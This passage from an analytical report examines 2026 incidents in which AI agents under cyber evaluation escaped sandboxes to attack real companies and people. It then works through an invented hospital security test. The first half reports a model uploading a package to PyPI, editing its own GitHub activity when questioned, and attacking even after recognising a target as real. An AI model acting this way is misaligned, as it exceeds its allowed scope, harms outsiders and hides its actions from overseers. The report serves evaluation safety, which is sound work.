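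Good records let evaluators find what these measures miss. Anthropic could reconstruct an attack from January because it had kept records of the model's reasoning and actions, and it later published the full record of the PyPI run so that others could check its analysis. For an audit, evaluators also need the exact prompt, the network settings, and a log of every outside connection. The log should be stored where the agent cannot change it, since Mythos 5 edited its own public activity on GitHub when someone questioned it. When a test involves two companies, they should agree beforehand on how to share these records. Irregular lists the lack of such an agreement among its lessons.

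### Whether a realistic test needs the internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical. Real attackers look things up, download tools and use online services, so a model tested without internet access may appear less dangerous than it is. A developer who relied on that result might release the model with weak safeguards, which could do much more harm than a faulty test. AISI gave the same reason for connecting its agents to the internet.

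Anthropic isolates evaluations by default but accepts that some may need access. For unreleased models, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. AISI, too, concluded that it had not reconsidered the risk soon enough as models improved.

Agents can get much of the benefit of internet access without an open connection. They can download software from a fixed local copy or through a filter that allows only a short list of addresses. Evaluators can also build an imitation package registry or code-sharing site inside the sandbox. The filter needs to allow downloads but not uploads, because an agent that can post messages or upload files to an allowed site can still harm people outside the sandbox.

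People are harder to imitate. A test of whether a model can deceive a software maintainer is fully realistic only if there is a real maintainer to deceive. Simulating the maintainer loses information, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a simulation. But the maintainer in AISI's incident had not volunteered, and an evaluator could have recruited someone who had. The need for realism is therefore a stronger reason to improve simulations and recruit consenting participants than to give models access to the whole internet.

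### Operations or model behaviour

Anthropic changed its explanation over the summer. On 30 July, it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests rather than in models failing to act as their developers intended. By 31 August, it blamed both operational security and the models, which had interpreted evidence in a way that let them continue and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

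The case for the July view is strong. Someone had left the connection open, Anthropic had told the models it was closed, and one fictional company had a real company's name. The models were following an instruction to attack something, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as planned.

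The July account is weak because it relied on what the models had written about their situation. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

The experiments behind the change are fairly convincing. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1 percent. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but rarely did while it had a task to finish.

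Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to uploading the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

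The model was even harder to deter in AISI's own case. When AISI researchers edited the summary of the model's earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replays of the GitHub attack, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

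All these replays were simulations, so a model that called its target simulated was correct. This makes it hard to know how often the same model would attack a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such behaviour as evidence of a fault, because the models gave invalid reasons for their conclusion. The original incidents support this recommendation, because the models gave the same kind of excuse when the targets were real.

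The uncertainty is greater for newer models. In Anthropic's imitation of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, but the models might instead have become better at noticing when they are being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI on this point. If awareness explains the lower rate, the models may not behave better outside tests.

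The open network connection and the model's recklessness both contributed. A sealed sandbox would have contained the model, and a more careful model would have left the real company alone when it found the connection. But evaluators can check a network connection before every run, whereas Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

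### What Irregular's account leaves out

In its disclosure, Irregular usefully describes the difficulty of monitoring and admits to human error in choosing the fictional name. The disclosure is less helpful as an incident report because its summary attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its three original incidents involved a different scenario. Both statements might be true if Irregular meant only the clash of names, but a reader of the summary would not know that other scenarios had also led to attacks.

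Irregular's account does not mention the PyPI attack, which affected more systems than any other incident. It also does not explain how the internet connection came to be open or how long it stayed open, and it gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 without the number of runs it is based on. Other evaluators need those details to judge whether their own tests have the same fault.

Irregular stresses that it gave the models the simulated target's internal addresses and never told them to attack the real domain. Anthropic says that its prompts did not limit where the models could look. These accounts can both be true, because telling an agent where its target is does not forbid it to go elsewhere. Irregular also argues that the case shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a reasonable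 point about hacking skill, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real.

Some of the gaps are understandable because Irregular was still investigating, had to protect its customers' confidentiality, and waited for those customers to publish first. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by testing the connection or reading more of the logs.

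### Outside reviews and common standards

So far, most of the evidence comes from organisations investigating their own tests, models or customers. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review all four incidents. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to staff, who may share confidential information, and to records from outside the period of the incidents. This broad access matters because Anthropic's first selection of records was incomplete. AISI has also said it intends to have METR review its incident.

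METR, which runs its own evaluations, also checked whether its agents had hacked third parties. In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence that they had, and promised more detail.

Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI has said it will take part. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop shared practices with industry that could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not seek to make them compulsory. Anthropic has more leverage over its own partners, because it can refuse to let them test unreleased models. It has no such leverage over an evaluator who works with another developer, or over a company that runs a freely available model against its own network.

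## A hospital test worked through, from authorisation to clean-up

This invented example shows how the safeguards fit together. A 600-bed English hospital wants to test two systems. Its CT triage tool moves head scans with suspected bleeding up the radiologists' reading list. Its deterioration score, which a prediction model recalculates every 15 minutes, alerts a nurse when a patient's risk is high. The hospital's capacities, delays and thresholds are made up, but many of its controls come from published standards and guidance.

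The hospital wants to know what an intruder already inside its office network could do to either system, and whether the security team would notice. For each part of this question, it looks for the safest setting in which it could find the answer.

| Question | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would an altered scan mislead the triage tool? | Offline copy | Testers can try thousands of scans, and a wrong answer harms nobody |
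| Would a flood of scans stop the tool? | Replica | The likeliest result is an outage |
| Would false vital signs hide a patient in danger from the score? | Duplicate of the data feed | The score runs on realistic data, but no chart changes |
| Would a nurse or radiologist act on a false result? | Simulation | The patient is an actor or a mannequin |
| Could an intruder change a file in the imaging archive? | Live system | The answer depends on real accounts, settings and connections |
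| Would the security team notice? | Live system | The answer depends on real logs and working habits |

*Five Strategies for a Safer EHR Modernization Journey*, which discusses the US Department of Veterans Affairs' record system, recommends a similar order for ordinary software. Developers should test with many users on a close copy of the live system until they have fixed every serious safety problem, and only then test live with a few users. The same rule suits an attack, so if the replica crashes, the hospital repairs the fault before anyone touches the live system. Because some AI agents went outside their scope in 2026, the hospital uses them only on the copies and has human testers do the live part.

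### Authorisation and the hazard log

Besides the usual signatures, the hospital gets the approval of its clinical safety officer, a clinician responsible for the risks of its software. Two NHS standards govern this work in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. The current versions are 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Hospitals must "have regard to" them, which is a weaker duty than having to comply. Parliament has since strengthened the law, and future versions will probably be binding.

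DCB0160 covers introducing and using software, not attacking it. However, a test temporarily changes how the hospital uses both systems, so the hospital adds the test's risks to the hazard log it already keeps for each. The standards may not help much with the details. NHS England's 2025 focus groups identified gaps on AI and on how complex systems interact, both central to this test. NHS England opened a public consultation on revising the standards on 29 June 2026, with a closing date of 11 September.

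The safety officer holds a workshop with a radiologist, a radiographer, a ward nurse, a network engineer and the lead tester. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* describes how a London team built its hazard log in the same way when it introduced a program for extracting information from clinical notes. The team identified risks from failures of the program, from clinicians accepting its suggestions without checking them, and from the connection to the record system, which might expose bugs in previously unused functions. An attack is even more likely to expose such bugs, because attackers look for functions that ordinary users ignore.

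The workshop also borrows from ISO 14971, the international standard that manufacturers use to manage the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability has two parts:

probability of harm = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability of a dangerous situation, such as a test scan in a real patient's file, and P₂ is the probability that this situation injures someone. Suppose the group guesses that one test scan in 200 will go to the wrong file, and that one in 20 of those will lead to an injury before someone removes it. The probability of harm is then 1 in 4,000 per scan. Nobody has accident data to support such guesses, so the hospital uses them to rank hazards, not to prove that the test is safe. Separating the two parts also helps it see where a control works. Reserved patient numbers reduce P₁, while a radiologist who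 compares old and new images reduces P₂.

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers should remove a hazard through design if they can, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. The hospital can remove the risk of a misfiled scan by using a copy of the archive. If it needs the live archive, it can set the archive to reject anything from the test machine that lacks a synthetic patient's number. A "test" label is the weakest control because it works only if someone reads it.

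| Hazard | How it could hurt a patient | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| A test scan enters a real patient's file | A doctor treats bleeding that the patient does not have | The archive rejects test scans without a reserved number |
| Test traffic delays an urgent scan | Treatment for a real bleed starts late | Rate limit, with test scans at the lowest priority |
| The deterioration score stops | A nurse examines a patient too late | Automatic check on the age of every score |
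| An alert about a synthetic patient reaches the rapid-response team | The team leaves someone who needs it | A filter blocks these alerts before they reach the pagers |
| The security team disconnects the archive | Nobody can open images | The control team must approve any disconnection |
| Staff dismiss a real fault as part of the test | Nobody repairs the fault or checks the patient | Staff treat every fault as real |

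### Devices that the testers may not touch

The exclusion list covers ventilators, infusion pumps, dialysis machines, bedside monitors and anything else that keeps a patient alive or warns that a patient is dying. This complicates testing of the deterioration score, because many of the vital signs it uses come from the bedside monitors. The testers are not allowed to follow the data back to the monitors, as an attacker might, so they start from a copy of messages the monitors have already sent.

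The hospital also puts a network filter between the test machines and the excluded devices. Engineers check the filter by trying to connect to a spare pump that they have put on the same part of the network as those devices.

As a result, the live test cannot show whether an intruder could reach or crash a monitor. The hospital attacks a spare monitor on a workbench instead. It also asks the manufacturer for its test reports and, for software covered by DCB0129, its clinical safety documents.

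### Rehearsing the restoration

For backups and downtime, the hospital uses ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a checklist from the US government office for health information technology. It recommends making a complete off-site backup every day and regularly testing a full system restore, ideally every month. The backups should include the system's settings as well as patients' data, and should be stored separately from the ordinary network so that ransomware cannot easily reach them.

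If the daily backup finishes at 2 a.m. and the test damages the imaging archive at 8 p.m., restoring the archive could lose 18 hours of scans, or up to 720 scans at a peak rate of 40 an hour. The hospital therefore makes a fresh backup just before the test. Engineers restore it onto the replica, compare its patient and image counts with those of the live archive, and open a sample of scans.

They also time the restoration. Three hours may be acceptable for repairing damaged data, but it is too slow if stroke patients can tolerate only a 20-minute interruption. The hospital would then need a faster way to restart the archive, and a way to work without it if the restart fails.

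### Staffing the downtime procedure

ONC's checklist recommends keeping enough paper forms in each patient area for at least eight hours. That minimum may be too low, because the checklist also recommends that large hospitals have a standby site that can take over in less than eight hours, and ideally activate it within two hours of a failure. A hospital that barely met both targets could be without its full record system for almost ten hours. The invented hospital prints enough forms for 12 hours.

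It also keeps a read-only copy of the health record so nurses can still look up allergies and earlier results. ONC recommends updating this copy at least hourly and testing it weekly. Every shift practises using the copy because its login may differ from the usual one.

Practice with paper records also matters. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reports that Aspirus Health, an American hospital group, ran five regional exercises and found that many staff had never worked with paper records. It also found that one sheet per order was not enough because several departments needed a copy.

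If the deterioration score fails, nurses can add up a standard early-warning score by hand, which takes an extra minute for each set of measurements. With 600 patients measured every four hours, this adds 150 minutes of work an hour, so the hospital brings in three extra nurses for each evening of the test. An extra radiologist is available to look at head scans as they arrive if the triage tool stops.

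The control team uses mobile phones because phones that depend on the hospital network could fail with it. This follows ONC's advice to keep emergency communication independent of the computers that run the health record.

### Marking synthetic patients

Some hospitals severely restrict the use of made-up test patients in the live record. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Testing in eStar Production Environment* (2022) bans ordinary users from testing there, even on their own records, and requires prior approval for every test patient.

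A notice to staff at CHFT, an NHS hospital trust in northern England, shows why. Its test patients had real addresses and GPs, and orders for them joined real queues. Clinical teams had reported test patients in clinics and on waiting lists, and letters could have gone to real homes. The notice does not mention any injuries, but it confirms that records of test patients do spread through a hospital's systems in practice.

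The hospital can avoid much of this by following NHS England's *Synthetic data in live environments*, a set of rules for the national referral service. Each synthetic patient has a surname beginning with XXTESTPATIENT and an NHS number beginning with 999, which no real person will ever be given. The address is that of NHS England's test data manager, so stray letters do not reach a stranger, and the GP practice is also synthetic. Users must sign an agreement before they receive these records, and they may not refer a synthetic patient to a live service without that service's written consent.

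NHS England also forbids test user accounts in live systems, so each tester needs a smartcard in their own name. This makes the clean-up easier because the record shows who changed what. Testers who capture a nurse's password should report it without using it to open the health record, because the audit log would attribute their actions to the nurse. The control team can instead give them read-only access to the same view of the record as the nurse has, and list this as a leg-up in the report.

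Messages between programs need marks as well. NHS Digital's *Guidance for testing against the DoS APIs*, which covers a national directory of health services, requires every test request to carry the case number "TEST". A program will still treat a marked patient as real unless someone has programmed it to act on the mark. Before the attack, engineers therefore add one synthetic patient to the live record and search for that patient in the laboratory, pharmacy, billing, paging and statistics systems. They add filters wherever the patient appears and repeat the check.

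A deterioration score may also need several hours of earlier measurements before it can respond. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* reports that developers often had to create or update data by hand to satisfy the timing rules in their program. The invented hospital creates the earlier measurements on the duplicate feed, where a false history cannot mislead anyone on the ward.

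### Harmless proof

Testers begin with accounts that can read data but not change it. If they find a way to change data, they demonstrate it only on data that belongs to the test. To show that ransomware could lock the archive, they encrypt one marked file that they put there themselves. To show that someone could steal the patient list, they count the records within reach and copy only a synthetic record. To show that an intruder could switch off the triage tool, they take a picture of the control without using it.

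Proving that testers could delete patients' scans takes more care. If they upload a marked scan and then delete it, they may show only that an account can delete its own files. It is better for the control team to scan a dummy with the hospital's CT scanner, which sends the images to the archive under its usual account. If the testers can delete that scan, they can probably delete real ones.

None of these proofs shows how long a criminal would need to encrypt the whole archive, or whether the encryption would reach the backups. The hospital can find out on a replica that includes a copy of the backup system.

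### The rate limit

The triage tool can process 120 studies an hour, where a study is the set of images from one examination. At the busiest time, it receives 40, which leaves a spare capacity of 80. The hospital lets the testers use 10 percent of it:

test rate = 0.10 × (120 − 40) = 8 studies an hour

Even at the busiest time, the tool would then be working at only 40 percent of its capacity.

An hourly limit is not enough, because all eight studies could arrive together. If the tool takes 30 seconds for each, an urgent scan behind them would wait an extra four minutes. The testers therefore send studies at least seven and a half minutes apart, which reduces the longest extra wait to 30 seconds. They send one study first and move to the full rate only after the control team has confirmed that the study reached the right destination.

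This calculation protects the tool but not the people who use it. The radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment took about ten minutes to read each scan. At eight an hour, test studies on the ordinary reading list would add 80 minutes of reading every hour, more than one radiologist could do, so the hospital sends them to a separate list.

### How much can go wrong before the test stops

If the test goes wrong, the testers may send more studies before anyone halts it. The expected number is

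exposure = test rate × (detection time + halt time)

If staff detect the fault in three minutes and halt the test in two, the exposure is 8 × 5/60, or about 0.67 of a study, meaning the testers would send one more study about two times in three and otherwise none. If the fault begins on a Friday evening and the test keeps running until someone notices on Monday evening, the exposure is 8 × 72, or 576 studies.

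Limiting how many studies can go unchecked protects the hospital from slow detection better than lowering the rate does. If the testers may send only eight studies before someone confirms where all eight went, a fault that nobody notices for 72 hours affects at most eight test studies. At one study an hour with no such limit, the same fault could affect 72.

Some faults affect real studies, which arrive at 40 an hour. A five-minute fault would affect about three of them, and a 72-hour fault could affect up to 2,880. Sending fewer test studies doesn't reduce these numbers once the fault exists, so the hospital has to put more effort into noticing faults than into slowing the testers.

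### Stop conditions

The hospital measures both systems for two weeks beforehand, so that it can set limits that an ordinary evening rarely crosses.

| Measure | Normal value | The test stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an urgent scan to reach the reading list | Up to 3 minutes | One takes 5 minutes |
| Response time of the health record | Under 2 seconds | It stays above 2 seconds for 3 minutes |
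| Images in the archive compared with the scanner's count | Equal | One image is missing |
| Age of each patient's latest deterioration score | Up to 15 minutes | One is more than 30 minutes old |
| Deterioration alerts across the hospital | About 6 an hour | There are 13 in an hour, or any alert about a synthetic patient reaches staff |
| Effect on a real patient | None | Anyone suspects one |

The two-second limit comes from ONC's recommendation on response times for important tasks. Slow systems can cause errors as well as waste time. If a nurse keeps pressing keys while a form loads, the computer may save the keystrokes and enter them in the wrong field when the form appears.

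If alerts arrive independently at an average of six an hour, chance alone will produce 13 or more in about one hour in 110. Over eight hours of testing, the probability of at least one needless halt is about 7 percent. Real alerts may arrive in clusters, for example after a shift change, which would make needless halts more common. A lower alert limit would detect trouble sooner but cause more needless halts.

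Counting alerts is also a slow way to notice that they have stopped, because about one hour in 400 would pass without any by chance. Checking the age of each score is better because it can reveal a failure within half an hour, but it cannot detect a score that is recent but wrong. To detect wrong scores, the hospital compares the live scores with those from a separate copy of the model running on the duplicate feed.

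A senior emergency nurse with no other duties that evening sits with the control team and can halt the test without asking anyone. The nurse has a direct line to the testers and can use a switch to cut their network connection if they do not answer. The nurse and testers practise the halt beforehand to check that it takes no more than two minutes.

Suppose an urgent head scan takes six minutes to reach the reading list on the first evening. The nurse halts the test and calls a radiologist, who reads the scan on the CT scanner's own workstation. Engineers later find that a routine software update caused the delay, and the hospital postpones the rest of the evening's testing. Losing that time is reasonable, because if the nurse had to prove that the testers were responsible before stopping them, the test would continue during the minutes when a real patient was most at risk.

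### What to tell the staff

The security team must not know when the attack will happen, but clinical staff who know nothing may waste time on a fault that the control team could explain immediately. The hospital therefore sends everyone the same notice that testers may attack some systems during the next four weeks. The hospital asks staff to treat every fault as real. If a result does not fit the patient, they should check it by hand and call a particular number.

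The live test runs for four hours on each of two evenings, or 8 of the 672 hours in the four weeks. If faults are no more common during the test than at other times, only about 1 percent of them will happen during it. Staff therefore have little reason to dismiss a fault as part of the test, and the security team would find it hard to stay on high alert for all four weeks. Some people will still be more careful than usual, so the result may slightly exaggerate how well the team detects attacks. Hospitals already accept some secrecy for realism, and ONC recommends at least one unannounced downtime drill a year.

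A few people outside the control team need the exact times because they might have to restore a service or move patients. They include the engineer on call for the archive, the radiologist in charge and the manager responsible for beds. They agree not to tell the security team. Whoever answers calls to the telephone number has the testers' log and the list of synthetic patients. They ask about the patient's condition first, then discuss whether the test could be the cause.

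The security team might respond to the attack by disconnecting the archive. To prevent this, the hospital requires staff to get approval from a senior manager, who belongs to the control team, before disconnecting a clinical system during an attack. A request for approval shows that the security team has detected the attack, and the manager can then reveal the test before a disconnection harms anyone.

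### What the restrictions cost

Each safeguard leaves something untested, and the hospital plans a safer way to study it.

| Restriction | What the live test cannot show | How the hospital can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Marked patients | Whether a nurse would notice a false result | Use an unmarked invented patient in a simulation |
| Harmless proof | How quickly ransomware would lock the archive | Encrypt the replica |
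| Rate limit | How many studies it takes to stop the triage tool | Flood the replica |
| Evening hours | How an attack would combine with the morning rush | Replay a morning's traffic on the replica |
| Early stopping | How staff would cope with a long outage | Run a downtime drill |
| Two evenings | Whether the security team would notice an intruder who moved slowly for months | Replay a slow attack in a copy of the logs |

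The rate limit also affects how much the hospital can conclude from a clean result. In eight hours, the testers can send at most 64 studies. If all 64 arrive in the right place, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. Sending 300 studies would take 37.5 hours on the live system but 2.5 hours on a replica running at full speed.

Paper exercises can also recover what a test loses when its patients are marked. *National monitor for the quality of medication surveillance* (Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Dutch hospital pharmacies. Pharmacists invent case histories based on real patients, add prescribing errors and decide beforehand how colleagues should handle the errors. Every three months, they email two cases to each participating pharmacy, which treats them like real patients and reports the errors it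 finds within a month. About 55 percent of Dutch hospital pharmacies use the scheme.

The invented hospital could give nurses paper charts in which a reassuring deterioration score contradicts the vital signs. Nothing would enter a live system, but the nurses, like the Dutch pharmacists, would know the cases were invented and might look harder for mistakes than they would during a busy shift.

### Removing what the test left behind

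After the second evening, the hospital closes the testers' accounts, cancels their smartcards, removes their programs and changes every password they captured. It also closes any openings it made in the network for the test. It keeps the synthetic patients in the health record a little longer, because deleting them there first would make copies elsewhere harder to find. Engineers search every connected system for the 999 numbers, delete what they find, and then search again.

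A clinician reads each synthetic record before anyone deletes it. NHS England warns that staff may confuse real and synthetic patients and enter a real person's data in the wrong record. If a nurse entered a real blood pressure in a synthetic patient's chart, the clinician moves it to the correct patient's chart. A merge, in which someone has combined a synthetic record with a real one, is harder to repair. Deleting the combined record would delete the real patient's history too, so engineers have to separate the two using the pre-test backup.

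The hospital then compares its data with the copy it made before the test. Staff have been working throughout, so many differences are legitimate. The changes that matter are

unexplained changes = all changes − changes by staff − changes in the testers' log

where the health record's audit log identifies the changes by staff. Every synthetic patient and marked file should also be gone.

*Assessment of the integrity of real-time electronic health record data* suggests that such comparisons are practical on a large scale. Its researchers saved weekly and daily copies of two tables from a system with about 2.4 million patients and 135 million encounters. They tested their scripts on simulated changes, in which they added, deleted and merged patient records and altered patients' details, and the scripts detected every change. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which kinds of change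 to look for. A script that compares patients' names and numbers would also miss an altered laboratory result.

Images need a different check, using a short code called a hash that a program calculates from each file. Changing even one pixel almost certainly changes the hash. The hospital should compare the hash of every older scan with the one recorded before the test, because a sample could easily miss a rare fault. If 3,000 randomly chosen scans showed no changes, up to 0.1 percent of the archive could still be damaged, or 5,000 scans in an archive of five million. Scans that arrived during the test have no earlier hash, so the hospital compares them with the originals that the scanner keeps for a few days.

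If anyone stopped a connection between systems during the test, engineers also check that every message sent by one system reached the other. ONC warns that a badly managed stop or restart can lose or corrupt data in transit without alerting users. If a laboratory result is lost, it may look as though nobody ordered the test.

Some effects appear only later. The next morning, staff check the waiting lists, laboratory orders and outgoing letters for synthetic patients. At the end of the month, they check the bills and the hospital's statistics. Before anyone trains a model on that month's records, they search the training data. They label every backup that includes part of the test so anyone who uses it knows to repeat the clean-up.

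The most important delayed effects are on patients. At the peak rate, up to 320 real studies could have passed through the triage tool during the eight hours of testing. A program picks out the studies that arrived late. A week later, when the consequences of a missed bleed would be easier to see, a clinician reads those patients' notes and the notes of patients whose deterioration scores were late. If the test contributed to serious harm, the hospital has a legal duty to tell the patient or the family.
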